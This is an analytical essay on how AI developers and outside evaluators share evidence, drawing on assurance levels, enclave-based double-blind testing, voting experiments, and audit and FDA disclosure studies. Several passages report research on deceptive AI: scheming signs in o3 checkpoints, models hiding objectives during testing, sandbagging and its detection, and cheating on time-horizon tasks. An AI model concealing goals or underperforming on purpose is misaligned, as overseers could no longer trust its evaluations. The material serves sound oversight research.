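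Some evidence exists only in checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version. MINT Research reports that Apollo wants outside assessors to examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo has tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, the rate at which the model sided with the grader against the developer's preferences rose from 40 per cent at an earlier checkpoint to 87 per cent at a late one. An evaluator with only the final model couldn't have seen that change.

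Two proposals from January 2026 sort these kinds of access into levels. Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator receives, in terms of access to the model, information about it and time:

- At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and read its answers, but gets little information about how the developer built it.
- At AL2, it also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, and gets substantial information about the model.
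- At AL3, it has full access to the internals, can retrain the model and gets comprehensive information.

They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define the standards. At the time, evaluators often got access near the bottom of the scale. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

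Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe what an auditor still has to take on trust. The cost figures in the table are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels depend on large investments.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can detect | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | most of what the company says | dangerous skills that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 or earlier |
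| AAL-2 | that the records it samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | that monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | most concealment, including large secret training runs | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | that nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | deliberate selective disclosure | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

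The upper levels matter for the disclosure problem because they let an auditor find out what evidence exists. At AAL-1, an auditor that receives three favourable test reports cannot tell whether there were others. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests but can still miss problems outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, process or decision and read internal messages about safety, so the company can no longer safely deny that an unfavourable report exists.

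Developers also have honest reasons to refuse deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design, or misuse a version without guardrails to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several companies might also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think legal and technical safeguards can probably contain these risks. But while the risks remain, an evaluator can't treat every refusal as a sign of bad results.

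### Why evaluators hold back too

Evaluators keep their test questions secret because a test loses its value once developers train models on it. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) cites an independent review that scored 26 AI benchmarks on how long they were likely to remain useful. The median score was 5 out of 100. MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, partly because it has reserve prompts that can replace those in use. In the two-vote model, a leaked test lowers the evaluator's accuracy because an unsafe AI trained on the questions is more likely to pass.

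Test material can leak without anyone intending it. When a model is tested through the developer's ordinary interface, the evaluator's prompts go to the developer's computers and may end up in later training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that they read as showing strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research points out that the research's abstract mentions "substantial instances" but gives no fraction. Some test material, such as questions about biological weapons, is also dangerous in itself.

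An evaluator may also have a strategic reason to withhold a result. If the developer alone decides whether to release, proof of a safe result can lead it to release a model that a more cautious evaluator doesn't want released, so that evaluator would rather not disclose the result. A developer that knows the evaluator has finished testing can respond as the sceptical buyer does, and take silence to mean that the evaluator found nothing wrong.

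### Testing a model without showing the questions

Developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their tests, so either side takes a risk by handing its material to the other. Secure hardware offers a way around this. The method relies on an enclave, a sealed computing environment in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure:

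1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
2. The processor produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code to run it, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
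4. Either side may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets. The hidden parts can use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the evaluator and shuts down.

Anthropic and the UK institute took part in a trial of the idea in 2024. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave produced proof that it had run only the code both sides approved. But neither side had a real secret to protect, because the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

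On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which two outside organisations tested its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used reserve prompts from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's responses either.

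The protection was weaker than the design called for. MINT Research relays three limitations from the technical report:

- Some of Google's code stayed hidden without going through the approved-list check, because rewriting it in open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software to confirm that it matched its fingerprint.
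- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

The last of these is the most awkward because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, and here that company was also the developer under test. The evaluators had much better protection than an ordinary interface would give, but they still had to trust Google to some extent. People from the participating organisations wrote the technical report, so it isn't an independent review.

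The pilot involved a model that had been on general release since July 2025, so no release depended on the result. AVERI graded the answers to its own test and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score. The computing overhead was below 5 per cent, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

The pilot solves only part of the problem of exchanging private evidence. It keeps the evaluator's test accurate by making it harder to leak, but it doesn't reveal anything the developer has learned from its own tests. It also leaves the developer less able to check the evaluator's report. If AVERI's report had been unfavourable, Google couldn't have looked at the prompts and responses to see whether the grading was fair. That makes the report close to cheap talk, unless the enclave also does the grading with code that both sides have approved.

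Other proposals would extend the method. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that would let users verify that the model they are talking to passed an audit. This addresses the worry that a developer might submit one version for testing and release another. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes placing an open-source language model inside an enclave to repeatedly check a developer's internal practice. That comes closer to reaching the developer's own evidence, although the checks could only be as good as the records the developer supplied.

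### Claims that tests cannot settle

An evaluator can check every detail of a test record and still not know whether the safety claim is true. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this is usually the case for the most serious claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. If both pass every time, a pass does not change the odds that the model is safe. Secure hardware would prove only that the model gave the recorded answers.

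They think behavioural tests are enough to establish limits on bias or to show that a model has a particular skill. The difficulty is with claims that something is absent, and it undermines the first step of the unravelling argument, in which the developer with the best evidence shows it. If a developer whose model has no hidden objective can't prove it, the evaluator can't tell that developer from any other, and the two sides are back to cheap talk on this point.

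Evidence from a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which linear probes, simple statistical tools that read this activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If those rates held for a new model, a clean result would multiply the odds that a response was honest by about 20 or more. But the researchers who tested the probes set up the scenarios themselves, and a model's hidden goals may not show up in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not mature enough to settle the matter alone. Evaluators also rarely get the access they would need. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let them analyse a model's internal activity without seeing its weights.

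Deeper access can make behavioural tests more revealing too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested ways to detect models that deliberately underperformed. Changing the prompts didn't work reliably, but retraining a model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out its full ability. This retraining sometimes improved honest models as well, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

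These limits affect how an evaluator should word a rule of "no evidence, no approval". No developer can prove that a model has no hidden objective, so a rule that demands such proof amounts to a ban on release. For an evaluator with a caution of 0.7, a ban is worse than relying on its own tests. The evaluator would do better to demand evidence that a developer can produce, such as complete logs, access to checkpoints and results after retraining. It should then allow for the remaining uncertainty when it decides how high a probability of "safe" that evidence can support.

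## Laboratory experiments on talk before a vote

The theory assumes that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them and that listeners know when to disbelieve them. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers to play games similar to the two-vote model. A typical experiment uses two jars, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue balls. A computer picks a jar at random, each member of a group privately sees one ball drawn from it, and the group votes on which jar it was. The experimenter knows which ball each person saw and can therefore count how often people lie about it.

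### Groups with the same interests

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested groups of three and six whose members all wanted to pick the right jar. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, and some took a non-binding straw vote first. Martinelli and Palfrey (2018) survey such experiments in *Communication and Information in Games of Collective Decision*. They report that members under unanimity voted strategically when there was no straw vote, and that when there was a straw vote, most members revealed their private signal and then voted for the jar the pooled signals favoured.

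Le Quement and Marcin (2017) found in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* that about 5 per cent of the straw votes were lies. Theory predicts fewer, because nobody in these groups had anything to gain by lying. Listeners were also more sceptical of other members' reports than they should have been. Lying at this rate makes a report only slightly less informative. If a speaker with an accuracy of 0.8 misreports 5 per cent of the time, a report of "safe" multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.3 instead of 4.

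In the laboratory, groups voting under a unanimity rule convicted fewer innocent people than groups voting under majority rule, contrary to the early theory of strategic juries. Martinelli and Palfrey report that the results fit a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would reduce their payoff more. The finding favours joint approval, because a wrongful release under that rule corresponds to a wrongful conviction under unanimity.

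#### Two kinds of unanimity

Joint approval requires agreement only for a release. Under another rule, everyone must agree on either decision, and the group remains undecided until then. In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022) call the first rule veto unanimity and the second consensus unanimity. An early draft of their study compares both with majority rule.

Each group had five members, and each member saw a ball that served as a signal with an accuracy of 0.7. Everyone earned 100 points for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. If a group reached no decision under the consensus rule, each member earned one point. Members could chat freely before voting, at no charge in some sessions and at 20 or 60 points a minute in others. In half the rounds, one member was an "expert" who saw three balls instead of one.

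When chat was free, groups talked a lot and made about equally good decisions under majority and consensus, and slightly worse ones under the veto rule. When chat cost money, groups under majority and veto talked less often, while only one of 640 groups under consensus did not talk. Consensus groups then made the best decisions, followed by majority groups and then veto groups. Adding an expert increased talk under all three rules but improved decisions only under majority and consensus.

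Simple arithmetic explains some of these results. Under consensus, five people voting by their own signals would fail to agree 83 per cent of the time, so they had to talk. Under majority rule, voting by their own signals gives the same decision as pooling them when everyone is equally accurate, so paying to talk would be a waste. Talk should have been valuable under the veto rule. Members who all follow the same equilibrium strategy without talking choose wrongly a third of the time, compared with 16 per cent if they share their signals. That difference is worth about 17 points to each member, whereas the average chat, at 16 seconds, cost about 5 points at the lower price.

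The veto groups may have talked less because their chat was harder to open. Puca and colleagues applied the voting rule to the chat as well, so one member could open it under consensus, but all five had to agree under the veto rule. If each member independently wanted to talk 80 per cent of the time, a consensus group would almost always talk, but a veto group would talk only 33 per cent of the time. One member could also end the chat under the veto rule. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a veto over the decision from that of a veto over the conversation. A developer and an evaluator usually have both vetoes, since either can decline to talk.

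### Groups with opposed priorities

Members' honesty is tested more when they want different things. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups of nine decide by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members' interests matched in some groups and conflicted in others. Members knew their own preferences but not each other's, and some groups could discuss the decision freely before voting.

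Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different decisions, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion made the differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. Most members reported their signal truthfully and then voted for the option that most of the announced signals favored.

This honesty might have depended on the design. Members who don't know one another's preferences have some reason to be honest, and a free conversation may make people friendlier. Le Quement and Marcin removed both conditions. Their groups had three members, each with a private signal that was 70% accurate, and decided by majority. Before voting, the members simultaneously sent one message each, "red" or "blue". Everyone could see which type of member had sent each message, but not which person.

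The two types had strongly opposed priorities. A "red" type earned 160 points if the group correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue and 10 if it was wrong. A "blue" type had the reverse. If red stands for release, the red type has a caution of 0.17 and the blue type has a caution of 0.83. Their preferred decisions can then be worked out for every set of signals:

| Signals for red, out of three | Probability that red is right | Red type wants | Blue type wants |
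|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | red | red |
| 2 | 0.70 | red | blue |
| 1 | 0.30 | red | blue |
| 0 | 0.07 | blue | blue |

The types disagree in the two middle rows, which come up 63 per cent of the time. Everyone knew that each mixed group contained two members of one type and one of the other. Le Quement and Marcin predicted that, in equilibrium, these groups would babble, meaning that their messages would convey no information.

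They found no evidence of it. About 82 per cent of the subjects consistently told the truth. The other 18 per cent consistently lied when their signal went against their own bias. For example, a red type in this group who saw a blue ball would say "red".

### Why most people told the truth

One possible explanation is that people care about the rest of the group. Le Quement and Marcin could test this because they also ran groups with only one type, and sessions in which everyone saw all three signals. Someone maximising the whole group's earnings would follow the majority of signals in a mixed group, but in a group of three red types would choose red unless all three signals were blue. When the signals were public, however, people voted in much the same way whatever the mix of types, so concern for the group is an unlikely explanation.

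Le Quement and Marcin think most subjects followed a simple rule of reporting what they saw and voting with the majority. When they voted, truthful subjects chose the decision rule that would have earned them the most in only 24 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for consistent liars. The researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary, but it suggests that many people were honest because they hadn't worked out how to gain by lying.

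The gain from lying was also very small. Suppose a red type sees a blue ball while the other two members tell the truth and follow the majority of messages. Saying "red" changes the decision only if the other two signals are split, which happens 42 per cent of the time. In those cases the lie raises the speaker's expected earnings from 31 points to 55. Averaged over all cases, it is worth about 10 points, or 7 euro cents. Someone who lied at every opportunity over 20 rounds would gain about €0.67, while average earnings were €10.50.

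If all three members are honest and follow the majority, the group chooses red 22 per cent of the time when blue is right. If one member always says "red" and the others believe that member, it does so 51 per cent of the time. So even when the overall rate of lying is low, a small group can often decide wrongly if one member lies whenever it helps them.

### How much lying talk can survive

Even so, a listener can learn something from speakers who sometimes lie. Suppose 18 per cent of developers say "safe" whatever their signal and the rest report it honestly. As in the earlier cases, the signal is correct 80 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. A report of "safe" then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 2.4, compared with 4 if every developer were honest. A report of "unsafe" is as informative as the signal itself, because only honest developers with an unsafe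 signal make it.

In Case 3, where the developer's caution is 0.3 and the evaluator's is 0.85, theory predicts that the evaluator never approves. But if it faced this mix of developers, it could reasonably approve whenever its own signal was safe and the developer said "safe". Together, these would put the probability of "safe" at 0.91. The evaluator's expected loss would be 0.054, instead of 0.075 if it never approved. The average developer's loss would fall from 0.35 to 0.126.

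Talk remains useful to this evaluator as long as fewer than about 55 per cent of developers would lie about an unsafe signal. However, each developer gains by lying while the evaluator still believes what it hears, so talk stays useful only if enough developers report honestly against their own interest. Students playing for a few cents may do so, but a company that has spent months preparing a release has much more reason to work out what it would gain from a false report.

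### One speaker and one listener

In some experiments, the speaker has no vote and only gives advice. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's game of biased advice. As theory predicts, messages conveyed less when the two sides' interests were further apart. But senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than they would in equilibrium. Le Quement and Marcin see the same mixture of simple and strategic players in their own results and in earlier work on cheap talk, including Cai and Wang's.

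Listeners don't always act on what they are told. Martinelli and Palfrey describe a 2006 experiment on voter turnout by Großer and Schram, in which two groups of six competed in an election. Some members could vote early and then tell another voter, truthfully or not, whether they had voted. When both belonged to the same group, listeners who heard that their partner had voted were much more likely to vote. When they belonged to competing groups, the messages had no effect on turnout, and Martinelli and Palfrey think listeners were right to ignore them. The competing groups' interests were directly opposed, unlike those of a developer and an evaluator.

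People may also focus too much on others' choices and too little on what others know. In a 2015 experiment that Martinelli and Palfrey mention, Goeree and Yariv let subjects pick between seeing an informative signal and seeing other people's past choices, which revealed nothing useful. Many picked the past choices. Hung and Plott had groups of ten vote one after another, and later voters sometimes followed earlier votes against their own signal.

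An evaluator with the same habits might give too much weight to a developer's announcement that it plans to release, even though the announcement may reveal nothing about the developer's tests.

Voting rules can also affect how much evidence people collect before they talk. Martinelli and Palfrey report an experiment by Elbittar and colleagues in which groups of three or seven could pay for a signal. Members bought information more often under majority rule than under unanimity, and some voted without buying any. If requiring joint approval reduced information gathering in the same way, the developer and evaluator would have less private evidence to share, however honest they were.

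### Evidence that can be checked

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with pairs of subjects. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders showed high numbers but hid many of the lower ones. If the argument held, every sender with a number above 1 would have shown it, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1. Instead, many receivers guessed too high after silence, especially when they didn't get repeated feedback on what silent senders had hidden. Senders were right on average about how receivers would respond.

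If an evaluator reads nothing into a developer's silence, the effect on a release depends on how cautious the evaluator is. Suppose its caution is 0.7, its own signal is safe, and every developer with safe evidence shows it. The evaluator should then hold if the developer stays silent. If it ignores the silence, it puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80 and approves, and wrongful releases rise from 2 per cent of all decisions to 10 per cent. An evaluator with a caution of 0.85 would still hold, because 0.80 is too low for it to approve.

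A written rule of "no evidence, no approval" would protect the less cautious evaluator without requiring it to judge what each silence means. The rule could be more useful than the theory suggests, since the laboratory results show that people don't reliably infer what silence means. Real evaluators also rarely find out what a silent developer knew, so they seldom get feedback that might teach them to be more sceptical.

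Checkable statements can still help voters choose well when speakers make them. Martinelli and Palfrey describe experiments by Houser, Stratmann and colleagues in which politicians could advertise truthfully to voters who didn't know which candidate was better. Free advertising was very effective at getting the better candidate elected.

In an experiment by Lupia, a politician could pay to propose an alternative to the existing policy. Voters couldn't see the proposal, but they drew conclusions from the politician's willingness to pay for it. So people can learn from some of another person's choices, even if they fail to learn from silence.

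### How closely the experiments match a release decision

None of these voting experiments puts two people with opposed priorities in a room and gives each a veto. The committee experiments in Martinelli and Palfrey's survey have between three and twelve voters, and a direct test of the two-vote game seems to be missing. The closest studies each leave out part of the problem:

| Study | Voters | Priorities | Voting rule | Talk |
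|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 3 or 6 | the same | majority or unanimity | straw vote |
| Goeree and Yariv | 9 | the same or conflicting, known only to each member | majority, two-thirds or unanimity | free discussion |
| Le Quement and Marcin | 3 | the same or opposed, known to all | majority | one word |
| Puca and colleagues | 5 | the same | majority, veto or consensus | free discussion, sometimes at a cost |
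| Two-vote model | 2 | may be opposed, known or unknown | joint approval | varies |

The missing combination of publicly opposed priorities and a veto matters because a veto makes it safer to mislead. Le Quement and Marcin tested publicly opposed priorities without a veto, so the 18 per cent lying rate they found is a poor estimate of how often people would lie with one.

A two-person experiment could use the payoffs from Cases 1 to 3. If people only follow the rule "report what you saw", they should be about equally honest in all three. If they respond to incentives, developers should be honest in Case 1 and overstate safety in Cases 2 and 3. The experimenter could then take away the developer's vote and see whether developers became more honest.

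The subjects also differ from a developer's staff. Le Quement and Marcin recruited 384 students at the University of Bonn, with an average age of about 23. The students answered control questions to make sure they understood the rules, but each played for only about 40 minutes and had nobody to consult. A developer's safety staff, lawyers and executives may all review an answer before it reaches an evaluator. Together they are more likely to notice when a false statement would help the developer, though they may also notice the legal risk of making one. The laboratory results don't show which effect is larger.

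The subjects had no reputation to protect, because messages were anonymous and the groups changed every round. They were honest anyway, so a developer who deals with the same evaluator repeatedly might be more honest than these students. The limited evidence on repeated voting is less encouraging. In a study described by Martinelli and Palfrey, Ali and colleagues compared committees that stayed together for several rounds with committees that changed each round, and found no important difference in how they voted. However, that experiment was about the order of votes rather than talk.

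Laboratory messages also make evasion difficult. A person who has seen a blue ball and says "red" has lied, and some people may dislike doing that even when it pays. A developer can instead leave out a bad result without lying. In Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, senders could not lie, but many withheld bad news. Asking a developer whether any test gave an unsafe result would therefore make better use of people's reluctance to lie than asking for a general account of the testing.

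## Field evidence from auditors in other industries

Unlike the students in the laboratory, who played for a few cents and had no clients to keep, professional auditors have their livelihoods at stake, and someone else can check their reports by repeating the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such checks in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their study provides the strongest causal evidence on whether outside assessors pass on what they find, because they changed the auditors' working terms at random.

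### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the trial chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year, and they reported to both the plant and the state regulator.

The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reporting. But a firm known for leniency could expect more business, and prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000.

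The regulator thought the reports too unreliable for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. This is close to the uninformative equilibrium of the cheap-talk models.

### What the trial changed

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

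- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
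- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

### How much the reports conveyed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 84.5 per cent of readings met the legal limit, but 55.7 per cent of the re-measured readings did. The gap was widest for particulates in the air. Auditors reported 7 per cent of those readings as above the limit, while 59 per cent were above it in the backchecks.

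Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate figures were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck figures. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrowly compliant figure was cheaper than measuring a very clean plant properly, so the auditors' reports failed to identify very clean plants as well as hiding violations.

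The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or 81 per cent. These results allow a rough estimate of how much more informative a "compliant" reading became. The estimate treats the backchecks as accurate and assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, so it favours the reports.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
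| Readings within the limit, by audit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Effect of a "compliant" report on the odds of compliance | × 1.5 | × 7 |
| Probability of compliance after a "compliant" report | 66% | 92% |

For particulates under the old system, a "compliant" report multiplied the odds by only about 1.1, so it told the regulator almost nothing.

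Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore came from firms changing what they reported when the terms of their work changed, rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the reduction was mostly in water pollution. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

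The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports about them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

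The new system did not get more plants to report. Each year, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group filed no audit, although the regulator could close them for not filing. Some of these plants had shut down or disputed that the rules applied to them. Duflo and colleagues also suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to file, which would have let them withhold bad results without faking any.

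### Which changes deserve the credit

Because plants were chosen at random for the new system, the trial shows that the package worked. But every plant under that system got auditor assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the trial can't separate their effects. It doesn't show that auditors would have become honest if the only change had been that plants stopped paying them.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well alone. Without backchecks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

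The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus started. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year. But no plants had the rest of the new system without the bonus in 2010, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

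Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is what we would expect if payment biased the ratings, though the agencies may have differed in other ways.

### What drug companies say about a refusal

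The evidence from Gujarat is about what outside assessors say. Evidence about what developers say comes from the drug industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company a "complete response letter" when it declines to approve a drug. For many years the FDA kept these letters private, and the company decided what to tell the public.

Lurie and colleagues, several of them FDA officials, compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They split each document into statements and looked for matches. Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the press release matched none of the FDA's statements. The press releases covered 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14 per cent.

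Companies were more open about requests for new trials. The FDA asked for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 letters, and companies mentioned the request in 19 of those cases. They may have disclosed these requests more often because a new trial causes a delay that investors would eventually notice. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

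The FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter when it finds an application too deficient to review. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

These studies measure what companies told the public. The regulator wrote the letters, so they don't show how honestly the companies had dealt with it. Press releases are also short, and Lurie and colleagues did not expect them to cover every point. US securities law requires companies to disclose what investors would consider important, and *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) objects that a refusal may not meet that test for every company. Even so, a reader who relied on the press releases would have missed most of the regulator's concerns.

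The FDA has since made such statements easier to check. It published more than 200 letters in July 2025, according to the trade outlet BioSpace, and that September it said it would release new ones as it made its decisions. Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA paused the policy in April 2026, after an unnamed company filed a petition against it. The agency released another 14 letters that July and told Fierce Biotech that it would keep releasing them, with sensitive details removed. If the policy lasts, researchers could test whether companies disclose more when they expect the FDA to publish the letter.

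### Whether early meetings change the outcome

Drug companies can also meet the regulator before they apply for approval. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), a consultancy report for the FDA, covered 77 applications. The FDA approved 52 per cent on first review when the company had met it at the end of mid-stage trials, compared with 29 per cent when the company had not. The difference was smaller for meetings shortly before submission, which dealt mainly with the format of the application. The approval rate was 47 per cent with such a meeting and 33 per cent without.

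The first comparison appears to rest on small numbers, 24 approvals out of 46 and 6 out of 21, and a simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 48 percentage points. The companies that held meetings may also have had better applications. On first review, the FDA approved 51 per cent of applications from companies with an earlier approved drug and 30 per cent from companies without one. In a follow-up covering 185 applications, Booz Allen Hamilton (2008) found that larger, more experienced companies used early meetings more. Neither report assessed the scientific merit of the drugs.

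The follow-up also compared applications by when the FDA found a major problem. The FDA approved 40 per cent on first review if it had found the problem before submission and 19 per cent if it found the problem during the review. Early warning may have given companies time to respond, but problems that are easy to spot early may also be easier to fix.

Companies often did not solve a problem after being warned about it. In the 2006 report, 71 per cent of applications with a key problem identified before submission still had it when the FDA made its first decision. Booz Allen Hamilton suggests that the FDA may not have made the severity clear, or that companies disagreed or did not want to delay. Some may have wanted a full review first so that they could fix everything together.

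*Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015) covers 232 applications made between 2008 and 2012. Companies that had received relevant advice succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the figures imply 70 per cent for the rest. The difference was much larger between companies that followed the advice and those that didn't. Among the 118 applications where compliance could be judged, 74 of the 88 that complied succeeded (84 per cent), compared with 13 of the 30 that did not (43 per cent).

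When these companies first asked for advice, the agency considered 79 of the 118 trial designs unacceptable. Fifty of the 79 later complied, and 43 of those succeeded, about the same rate as for designs that were acceptable from the start.

These meetings probably influenced what companies did, but the link with approval is hard to interpret. The agency that gave the advice also judged the application, so meeting its requirements would help even if the advice contained no new information about the drug. A company that can afford to redesign a trial may also have a stronger drug. Much of what a regulator conveys in such a meeting is the standard it will apply. In the two-vote model, this tells the company how cautious the regulator is rather than what its evidence shows.

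### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI developers usually choose who tests their models and on what terms. Like the auditors in Gujarat, an evaluator that hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no fee. Certificates and the threat of losing them did not keep those auditors honest, so an AI certification scheme without independent checks could fail in the same way.

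A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random sample of AI tests, which would expose invented results. Repeating tests works best when two competent teams should get nearly the same answer, as they would when measuring the concentration of a pollutant in a chimney. The time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two honest evaluators could report very different figures. There is also no agreed time horizon that separates a pass from a violation.

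Paying evaluators for agreement could discourage them from reporting what they know. Suppose a very good evaluator finds a dangerous skill that a second evaluator would detect only 30 per cent of the time. If the first evaluator reported the skill, it would lose its accuracy bonus in 70 per cent of cases. Both evaluators could also agree and be wrong, for example by concluding that a model has no hidden objective when it does.

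Random assignment would be difficult too, because few organisations can test an AI model for the most serious risks, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation better than a new evaluator for every model.

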